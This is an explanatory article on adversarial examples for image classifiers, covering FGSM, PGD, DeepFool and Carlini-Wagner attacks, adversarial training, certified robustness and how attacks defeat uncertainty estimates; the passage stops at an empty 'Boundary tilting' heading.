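# Adversarial examples and attacks on the uncertainty estimates of neural networks

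## What adversarial examples and uncertainty estimates are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by a small change chosen to make a machine-learning model's output wrong. For example, an attacker might take a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and shift its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives it a different label. An uncertainty estimate is a number that comes with a model's answer and ought to be high when the answer is unreliable. If it were reliably high on adversarial examples, the model's operator could discard those inputs or pass them to a person, and a successful attack would cause some delay rather than a wrong decision. Whether this works depends a good deal on what the attacker may do and which number the operator watches, so both need exact definitions.

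### From spam filters to deep networks

The problem is older than deep learning. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Every change to an email makes it less useful to the spammer, since a message altered too far no longer sells the product. The spammer therefore looks for the least damaging changes that get the message past the filter, and leaves the message alone if even those would lose more than getting through would gain. Dalvi and colleagues worked out this strategy for naive Bayes, a simple filter that adds up the evidence from each word separately. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, count this as the field's first work and object to the many papers that date its beginning to 2014.

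*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) extended such attacks to nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks. The method follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the classifier's score fastest.

Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they had found adversarial examples in deep image networks. According to Biggio and Roli, the team was studying what the networks had learned, not security. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and expected to see the background or the shape of the object change. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. Much larger random noise caused far fewer errors, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. An image that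 fooled one network often fooled others too, including networks with a different architecture or different training data.

### The attacker's problem

Write x for the input, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. Researchers pose the attacker's problem in two forms. One fixes a budget ε, the largest size of change allowed, and asks for the most damage within it:

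maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here f is the model and L is the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, most often the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their account of attack and defence on this expression. An attacker solves it for one input, while a defender uses adversarial training to look for weights that keep its value low on average. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) approximates the solution in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does so in many.

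The other form fixes the outcome and asks for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ for which the model's label for x + δ differs from y.

Szegedy and colleagues used a version of this problem, and Dalvi and colleagues had in effect done so earlier with the cost of editing an email. Its solution shows which budgets are large enough for an attack, because an attacker with budget ε can change the label exactly when the smallest sufficient δ is no larger than ε.

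The two forms affect uncertainty estimates very differently. The smallest sufficient change stops just across the decision boundary, where the two leading classes have nearly equal probabilities and a two-class model is about as uncertain as it can be. Maximising the loss uses up the budget and tends to carry the input well past the boundary, to a confident error. Catching only barely misclassified inputs is therefore an easy test for a detector. Biggio and colleagues remarked that a defender can stop an input that only just crosses the boundary by adjusting the decision threshold slightly. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed, and recommend testing security with the most confident error within the budget.

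The size ‖δ‖ depends on the norm used. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the ℓ∞ size is 0.03 and the ℓ2 size is 1.74. If the attacker changes only one value, from 0 to 1, both sizes are 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 therefore allows only the first change, and an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows only the second. Neither norm closely matches what people see. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, states that no distance in use is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity.

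In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the network to output a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, whereas in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. A targeted attack is never easier than an untargeted one, because an attacker can carry out an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack towards each wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original input.

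### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. An attacker with query access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be labels alone or may include confidence scores. Biggio and Roli caution against describing this second attacker as ignorant. Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and anyone who knows its task has a fair idea of its training data.

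That knowledge is enough for an indirect attack. Biggio and colleagues had the attacker collect similar data, label it by querying the target where possible, and train a substitute model on it. The attacker then computes adversarial examples on the substitute and submits them to the target. This works because an input that fools one model tends to fool another, as Szegedy and colleagues observed. This tendency, called transfer, varies in strength. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under attacks without access to the network. An evaluation that used only transferred examples would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by 18 points.

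### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. There are too many perturbations to test them all, so an attack tries only some. If the attack succeeds on an input, the model is not robust on that input, but if it fails, it may have missed an adversarial example. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

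Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a nonlinear classifier. They guessed that the nonlinearity gave protection. But their attack was better suited to linear classifiers, and once the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues was available, Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that nonlinear detectors were also vulnerable.

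A proof of robustness uses the margin, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its score for some other label. If the smallest margin over all allowed perturbations is positive for every other label, no allowed perturbation can change the answer. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of such proofs, explains that finding the smallest margin exactly is NP-complete, which makes it impractical for networks of ordinary size. Most methods instead compute a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest margin. If this bound is positive for every other label, the input is safe. Otherwise, either an adversarial example exists or the bound was too loose, and the method does not show which. The share of inputs with a proof, called the certified accuracy, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that a network that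 survives one attack may fall to a better or unseen one, whereas a proof holds against all attacks within the budget.

In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), the best CIFAR-10 model trained without extra images classifies 81.6% of unaltered images correctly. For 70.6% of images, it is proven to stay correct under any change with an ℓ2 norm of at most 36/255 (about 0.14). At three times that budget, the figure falls to 42.5%. The 11-point gap between the first two figures includes both images that have adversarial examples within the smaller budget and images that have none but for which the proof was too loose to show it.

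On some networks, the upper bound on robust accuracy found by attacks is close to the proven lower bound. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) corrected three weaknesses of gradient attacks and tested the corrected attacks on networks trained to be provably robust. The corrections changed accuracy under PGD by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points and, in one CIFAR-10 case, brought it within 0.46 points of the proven lower bound. The bounds are not typically this close. Feng, Rudner and colleagues note in *Attacking Bayes* (2024) that certified guarantees apply only to much smaller perturbations than those in standard attack benchmarks.

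### Confidence, calibration and entropy

A classifier computes a score zₖ for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The largest probability is the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model correctly classifies 80% of the inputs on which its confidence is 0.8. Calibration is defined on average over a population of inputs, but an attacker chooses individual inputs from outside that population, so good calibration on ordinary data does not guarantee that the model's confidence is reliable on the attacker's inputs.

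Predictive entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, uses all the probabilities, not just the largest. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln C for C classes, when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

High entropy can have two quite different causes. A smudged digit may really be ambiguous between a 1 and a 7, in which case more training would not help. Or the input may be unlike anything in the training data, so that the model's answer there is close to arbitrary. A single network's probabilities do not separate these, but a collection of networks can. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) supplies such a collection by putting a probability distribution over its weights and averaging the predictions. The entropy of the averaged prediction then splits exactly, as Feng and colleagues set out:

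total uncertainty = expected data uncertainty + mutual information.

The first term on the right is the average of the individual networks' entropies. The second is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much the networks disagree. This term represents epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge of the right model.

Suppose two equally weighted networks classify an input into one of two classes. One predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). Their average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which gives a total entropy of 0.693 nats. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats. This part of the total is data uncertainty, and the remaining 0.368 nats is disagreement between the networks. If both networks had predicted (0.5, 0.5), the total would still be 0.693 nats, but all of it would be data uncertainty.

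If an attacker perturbs the input until both networks predict (0.05, 0.95), their disagreement falls to zero and the total entropy falls to 0.199 nats. If the first class is correct, the model is now confidently wrong, yet both measures indicate low uncertainty. The decomposition doesn't prevent this because all its terms are functions of the input, so an attacker who can change the input can try to change them.

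Gaussian processes, models that predict from similarity to the training points, offer another measure, a variance attached to each prediction.

### Abstaining, and three ways it can fail

In selective prediction, the operator sets a threshold τ, and the model answers only when its estimated uncertainty is at or below τ. With τ at 0.5 nats, the pair of networks above would abstain on the original input and answer on the perturbed one. A lower threshold catches more errors but also rejects more ordinary inputs, so Feng and colleagues judge a model by its accuracy over a range of thresholds.

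Natural images occupy a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. Researchers hoped that abstaining would stop adversarial examples because they thought an adversarial perturbation pushes an image out of this part, into regions with no training data. Training forces networks that fit the data equally well to agree only near the data, so in these regions they should disagree and the mutual information should rise.

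This picture is reasonable for perturbations that occur by accident. For it to hold against an attacker, the networks must disagree on every harmful perturbation within the budget, including those the attacker searches for specifically to keep the networks in agreement. Biggio and colleagues had already given a reason for an attacker to stay near the data. A substitute model is a poor guide to the target model in regions where neither has seen examples, so they added a term to the attacker's objective that rewards closeness to known legitimate inputs.

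An attack can make an uncertainty estimate fail in more than one way, and accuracy captures only part of the damage. The plainest failure is a wrong label with low uncertainty. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used FGSM on a network that reads handwritten digits; it misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found similar behavior in CLIP, a much newer model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. Under three white-box attacks with a budget of 1/255, accuracy and predictive entropy both fell on most of 16 datasets, so an operator relying on entropy there would have trusted the attacked images more than the clean ones.

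An attacker can also make a model uncertain about a label it still predicts correctly. Accuracy does not change, but a system that abstains when uncertain stops giving answers, and if people handle the rejected cases, they receive many ordinary ones. Lowering confidence can be difficult. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), which adapts attacks on confidence to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, reports that a straightforward attempt to raise confidence brought it nearly to 1, while the matching attempt to lower it often left it far from the worst case, in which all classes are equally probable.

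The remaining failure concerns foreign inputs, which belong to none of the model's classes, such as a letter shown to a network trained only on digits. No label is correct for such an input, so the model should abstain. The attacker tries to make the input look familiar enough for the model to answer. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) attacked the predictive entropy of a BNN trained on handwritten digits, using a test set split evenly between digits and foreign characters. It found that even small perturbations changed the entropy enough to severely undermine the separation between the two groups. Robust accuracy does not measure this failure, because it is computed only on inputs that have a correct label.

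## The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions, and that a linear function with enough inputs necessarily has adversarial examples. An earlier explanation was that deep networks are highly nonlinear, so training could plausibly leave small pockets of wrong answers scattered between the training images.

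### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b from an input x with n values, where w holds one weight for each value. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, they raise the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative, so η = ε sign(w). The score then rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts η instead. The shift in the score grows with n, even though no single value changes by more than ε.

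For example, MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so n = 784. Suppose that every weight has size 0.02 and that ε is 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white. The shift is 0.1 × 0.02 × 784 = 1.57. An image with a score of 1 has a probability of 0.73 under the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The attack lowers its score to −0.57 and its probability to 0.36, which changes the label. If the attacker instead adds or subtracts 0.1 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.02 × √784 = 0.056, which is 28 times smaller and leaves the probability at about 0.72. This explains why random noise much larger than an adversarial perturbation causes far fewer errors, as Szegedy and colleagues had observed.

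The shift is proportional to n only if the weights stay the same size as the input grows, which is not guaranteed. If pixel values varied independently and the weights shrank as 1/√n, so that ordinary scores stayed in the same range, the shift would still grow, but only as √n.

Goodfellow and colleagues connect this to the precision of the data. Digital photographs often use 8 bits per value and so discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not respond to changes that small, but a linear classifier does if enough of them align with its weights.

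Although deep networks are nonlinear, their designers build them from nearly linear parts because gradient descent trains such parts easily. For example, a ReLU unit outputs max(0, t) for input t, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore guessed that an attack derived for a linear model would also work on a deep network.

### Deriving the attack

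For a small change δ, the loss is approximately L(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker can't affect L(x), so the task is to maximise g·δ = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ with no δᵢ larger than ε in size. The limit on one value does not depend on the others, so the attacker can maximise each term separately, by choosing ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives

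δ = ε sign(g),

which raises the linearised loss by ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|, the most that any perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget can achieve. (Under an ℓ2 budget all the changes draw on one total length, and the best δ points along g itself.) The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this formula to a real network:

1. Run the network on x and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Propagate the loss back to the input, which gives one gradient value for each input value.
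3. Add ε to every input value with a positive gradient and subtract ε from every value with a negative one.
4. Clip the result to the valid range of pixel values.

The attack takes about as much computation as one training step. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired wrong label and moves the input against its gradient.

For a two-class linear model, FGSM gives the exact worst case, since the loss always rises as the score moves away from the correct side. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression model that separates MNIST 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% at ε = 0.25. Nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the altered digits easily. A much smaller ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet,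 a large image network, gave to a photograph.

### What FGSM did to different models

The table shows the error rates and the average confidence of the wrong answers that Goodfellow and colleagues measured on FGSM examples. The CIFAR-10 images had been rescaled, so their ε is not directly comparable with the others.

| Model | Data | ε | Error rate | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
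| Softmax regression, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Maxout network after adversarial training | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The maxout network made fewer mistakes than the linear model on MNIST, but it was much more confident in them. This makes attacks on the deeper maxout network harder to detect by monitoring confidence.

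The radial basis function (RBF) network, by contrast, lost confidence when the attack fooled it. Each of its outputs is high only near a centre in input space and falls towards zero with distance, and the outputs need not sum to one. Its average confidence was 60.6% on ordinary digits and only 1.2% on the adversarial digits it got wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune" in this sense. The test was mild, however, because FGSM as used here pushes an image away from its correct label, and an image that ends up far from every centre gets low confidence for every class. An attacker who wanted a confident error would push towards the centre of a different class. RBF units also generalise poorly, because they respond only to inputs close to what they have seen, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions to a low error even on the training set.

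The linear explanation also predicts that confidence should rise with distance from the training images, because a linear score keeps growing as the input moves further in a direction that increases it. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise to the MNIST models and counted an error whenever any class received a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression made it on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none. They could train a maxout network to reject all the noise images, but a single gradient sign step applied to the noise still fooled it.

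The linear view offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks. On this view, the examples fill broad regions, so any perturbation that is large enough and points closely enough along the gradient will fool the network. Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so they should have similar gradients too. Transfer is harder to explain if adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, because there is no obvious reason why two networks should have pockets in the same places. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear view by taking examples that fooled a deep maxout network and showing them to two shallow models. When the shallow model also made a mistake, softmax regression chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Softmax regression is the linear model of the two, so its higher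 agreement supports their account. But 54.3% is also far above the 11% that random choice among nine wrong labels would give, and some agreement would occur anyway because certain digits look alike. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that linearity does not explain all the errors that transfer.

Averaging the predictions of twelve maxout networks trained with different random seeds did little to prevent misclassification. The error rate was 91.1% on examples designed against the whole group and 87.9% on examples designed against only one member. The experiment did not measure how much the twelve networks disagreed.

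Measurements of how linear a network is near an input have led to different conclusions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the linear pieces of a network along a line from an image, found more of them in FGSM directions than in random ones, and concluded that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* followed the score of the target class from an image to its adversarial example and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. These findings can both be true, because a line made of many short pieces can still be almost straight. FGSM needs the network to be only approximately linear, and only over the distance that the attacker is allowed to move.

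### Many steps instead of one

FGSM computes the gradient once and then moves the full distance. Suppose that in one direction the loss starts at 1.0, rises to 1.3 at a change of 0.03, and then falls to 0.6 at a change of 0.1. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 would move past the peak and end at a loss of 0.6, lower than where it started. An iterative attack with steps of 0.01 would climb to the peak and stay near it.

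Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned FGSM into such an attack, which they call the basic iterative method. It recomputes the gradient after each step and clips the image so that no value ends up more than ε from the original:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α sign(∇L(xₜ))).

They used α = 1, with pixel values from 0 to 255. A budget of 8 took 10 steps and a budget of 16 took 20. They compared the methods on Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the accuracy at the smallest budget tested, 2, but raising the budget as far as 32 made almost no further difference. Above 32, FGSM succeeded mainly by adding so much noise that people could not recognise the picture either. The iterated attacks found much finer perturbations. An iterated attack that steps towards the class the network considers least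 likely made the network misclassify over 99% of images, compared with 63% to 69% for FGSM.

Mądry and colleagues used the same update but started it from a random point within the budget. Most researchers now use the name projected gradient descent (PGD) for this attack, although it increases the loss. "Projected" refers to the clipping step, which returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack instead scales any perturbation longer than ε back to length ε. The random start matters because the loss may have several peaks, and an attack that always starts at the original image can keep finding the same one.

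A search like this might easily miss the highest peak, so Mądry and colleagues looked at how much the peaks differ. For five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The peaks were far apart, with perturbations at nearly right angles to each other, but their heights were very similar, and no run found an outlier. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss will do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that there may be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods don't find. The conjecture is also no help for networks with gradient masking, whose gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

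Some adversarial perturbations had a negative dot product with the loss gradient at the original image. Under a linear approximation they should have lowered the loss, but they raised it. The linear explanation therefore accounts for why adversarial examples exist and why a single step often finds one, but it does not account for some of the examples found at larger perturbation budgets.

### The smallest change: DeepFool

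DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack use gradients to search for the smallest change that alters the label. For a linear score, the decision boundary is the plane where w·x + b = 0, and the shortest path to it is perpendicular, with length |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. In the MNIST example with a score of 1, ‖w‖₂ is 0.02 × 28 = 0.56, so the distance is 1.79. All the weights in that example have the same magnitude, so each pixel changes by 0.064, and FGSM with ε = 0.1 goes well past the boundary.

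*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended this to deep networks by applying it repeatedly. At each step, DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image. It estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class k by dividing the difference between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then moves the image to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Since the steps tend to converge onto the boundary without crossing it, DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across. It usually took fewer than three steps. The procedure is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

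To fool a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool needed perturbations averaging 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 12% for FGSM. On GoogLeNet the figures were 0.19% and 4.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, because FGSM optimises for the ℓ∞ norm and because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave it a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. When they measured the perturbations by the ℓ∞ norm, DeepFool's were smaller by a factor of only two or three.

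DeepFool is useful for measuring the distance to the decision boundary, but an uncertainty threshold easily detects its examples because they lie just past that boundary.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack also looks for a small change, but the attacker can choose how confident the resulting error should be. It begins with the problem of finding the smallest δ for which the network outputs a target label t. Optimisers handle the condition on the label badly, because a label either changes or it doesn't. The attack replaces the condition with a penalty:

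minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·h(x + δ), where h(x′) = max( maxₖ≠ₜ zₖ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ ).

Here zₖ is the network's score for class k before the softmax. The inner part is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. Reducing this difference lowers the penalty until the target's score is κ above every other class's score. After that, the optimiser can lower the objective only by shrinking the perturbation.

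In a two-class model, an attack with κ = 0 stops at the decision boundary, where each class has a probability of 0.5 and the entropy is at its maximum of 0.693 nats. With κ = 5, the wrong class has a probability of 0.993 and the entropy is 0.04 nats, which would get past most thresholds. This requires a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner introduced κ partly to help adversarial examples transfer between models. Between two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, the share of examples that transferred successfully rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20.

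Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so the attack writes the altered image as ½(tanh(u) + 1) and searches over u, which can take any value. The attack also needs a suitable c. If c is too small, the perturbation is too small to succeed, and if c is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps for each, although most runs were close to their final result after 1,000.

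The paper compared seven penalties. The worst, the cross-entropy loss used in earlier attacks, produced perturbations three times as large as the best. Its gradient was around 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example, so a value of c large enough to start the search was far too large for the rest of it. The raw scores change much more evenly between the two images.

On Inception v3, when the attacker accepted any wrong label, FGSM, its iterated version and the CW attack all succeeded on every image with an average ℓ∞ change of 0.004, provided that FGSM could try different budgets on each image. When the attacker wanted a randomly chosen label, FGSM succeeded on 2% of images, the iterated version on 99% and the CW attack on 100%, so most of the improvement over FGSM came from taking more than one step.

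### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

A defender can use any of these attacks to generate training data. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

minimise over θ: E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem for a fixed budget. In practice, for each batch of images the defender runs an attack against the current network and then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images with their correct labels. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, justifies this for smooth functions: at the true worst-case perturbation, the gradient of the ordinary loss is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds, because ReLU networks have kinks and the attack only finds an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues observed that the worst-case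 loss fell steadily during training anyway.

In logistic regression the inner maximum has a closed form. With labels y of 1 or −1, the attacker lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by exactly ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|, so the defender minimises log(1 + exp(ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| − y(w·x + b))). In the MNIST example ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| is 1.57, and the defender has to train the model to have margins larger than that or smaller weights. This resembles weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, except that the penalty fades once an example has a large margin.

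For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with FGSM. They gave equal weight to the loss on ordinary images and the loss on FGSM examples, and recomputed the examples as the network changed. The MNIST maxout network's error on FGSM examples fell to 17.9%, and its error on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, presumably because random changes mostly cancel. However, when the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

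In the same experiment, FGSM examples computed on the original network and transferred to the adversarially trained one caused 19.6% errors, more than the 17.9% from examples computed on the trained network itself. An attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who can't, so in retrospect this result suggests that FGSM was failing to find some adversarial examples.

PGD gives a better approximation but takes much more computation. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) notes that every attack step requires another full pass of backpropagation, so training with seven steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. That project used 53 machines for PGD training on ImageNet. PGD training also requires a larger network. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, even though they could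 learn the ordinary task. Because of these demands, one-step training remained attractive after its weaknesses were known.

### How one-step training fails

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that training Inception v3 on one-step examples protected it from one-step attacks but not from iterated ones. At a budget of 8 out of 255, the training raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 27.2% to 74.5%, close to the 77.6% on unaltered images. Under an iterated attack with the same budget, the trained network scored 3.0% and the undefended one 1.8%. Under another iterated attack, the trained network scored 23.5%, slightly below the undefended network's 26.4%.

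In some runs, Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones. They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and its single step changes the image so simply and predictably that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Label leaking had also occurred in Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network, but on only 79 of 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed. Kurakin and colleagues reported that the effect vanished when the attack didn't use the correct label, and recommended using the network's own prediction instead.

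That may not fully solve the problem. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) observed the same effect without giving the attack the correct labels, and argued that it follows naturally from one-step training. In the trained networks, a full step in the direction of the gradient could lower the loss.

This is the loss curve from the earlier example, which peaks at 0.03 and is low again at 0.1. One-step training checks the loss at a single point per image, at the far end of the jump. The network can lower the loss there by becoming robust throughout the allowed region, which is hard, or by reshaping the loss so that the gradient leads to a harmless point, which is much easier. The training objective does not distinguish between the two. The inner maximum in the min-max problem is therefore important, because if the attack does not find it, training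 improves the network at the wrong points.

Researchers call the sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through one-step training, accuracy under PGD collapses towards zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises, so a defender who monitors only FGSM won't notice the problem. Mądry and colleagues described the end result before the term was common. At large budgets, their FGSM-trained networks did poorly on ordinary images and had no robustness to PGD. At small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD found similar examples, so FGSM was a reasonable attack to train against.

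Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a different problem with training on FGSM examples. They trained several already trained networks for five more epochs on adversarial examples alone. With DeepFool examples, robustness rose and test error on ordinary images fell a little. With FGSM examples, test error rose in every case, from 11.5% to 21.2% for one CIFAR-10 network, and robustness sometimes fell. Their explanation is that FGSM's perturbations were so large that some altered digits looked like other digits but kept their old labels. Consistent with this, robustness also fell when they made DeepFool's perturbations two or three times larger. The remedy in this case would be a smaller ε, and a better inner attack with the same ε would not help.

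Another proposed fix is to train on one-step examples computed on other networks, so that changes in the trained network's own gradients can't weaken the examples. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes this as a response to the finding that gradient masking accounts for most of the robustness that one-step training seems to give. Mądry and colleagues reply that this method does not stop an attacker who runs PGD with access to the weights.

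### What an FGSM test is worth

FGSM still has some uses because it takes little compute. It quickly shows that an undefended model is vulnerable, and it can supply training examples with small perturbations if the defender also checks the network with PGD. It also suits experiments that need many altered images. Kurakin and colleagues used it for most of their tests with printed pictures, in which a large fraction of adversarial images still fooled the network after being printed and photographed with a phone.

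FGSM may also suit attackers who cannot see the target's weights. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues found that one-step examples transferred somewhat better than iterated ones, and recommended them for such attacks. But when Mądry and colleagues transferred examples to their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network from an independently trained copy, examples made with PGD, an iterated method, lowered its accuracy 2.8 percentage points further than FGSM examples did.

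An FGSM result is very weak evidence that a defence works. Even on the PGD-trained networks, where one would expect the two methods to agree most, FGSM overestimated robustness. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The MNIST network's accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts, so the error rate more than doubled.

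A defense can stop FGSM and still fail against a stronger attack, as defensive distillation did. This method trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, and Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that it mitigated FGSM examples. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found that the training made the network's scores so large that the softmax saturated and most gradients rounded to zero, which left FGSM no direction to follow. The CW attack works on the scores directly, and it succeeded on every image. Distillation did increase the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, but that is a small benefit compared with the near-immunity that earlier tests had suggested.

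A reported robust accuracy can sometimes be shown to be wrong without running a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues mention a defence by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, tested only with FGSM, with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy at ε = 0.7 is at most 10%.

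## Other explanations of adversarial examples and how they were tested

The linear explanation shows how many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in a network's output. It explains less well why a trained network is sensitive to changes that people cannot see. Researchers have proposed other explanations based on the angle of the decision boundary, the geometry of high-dimensional data, the patterns in the data and the way networks store what they learn.

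### Boundary tilting

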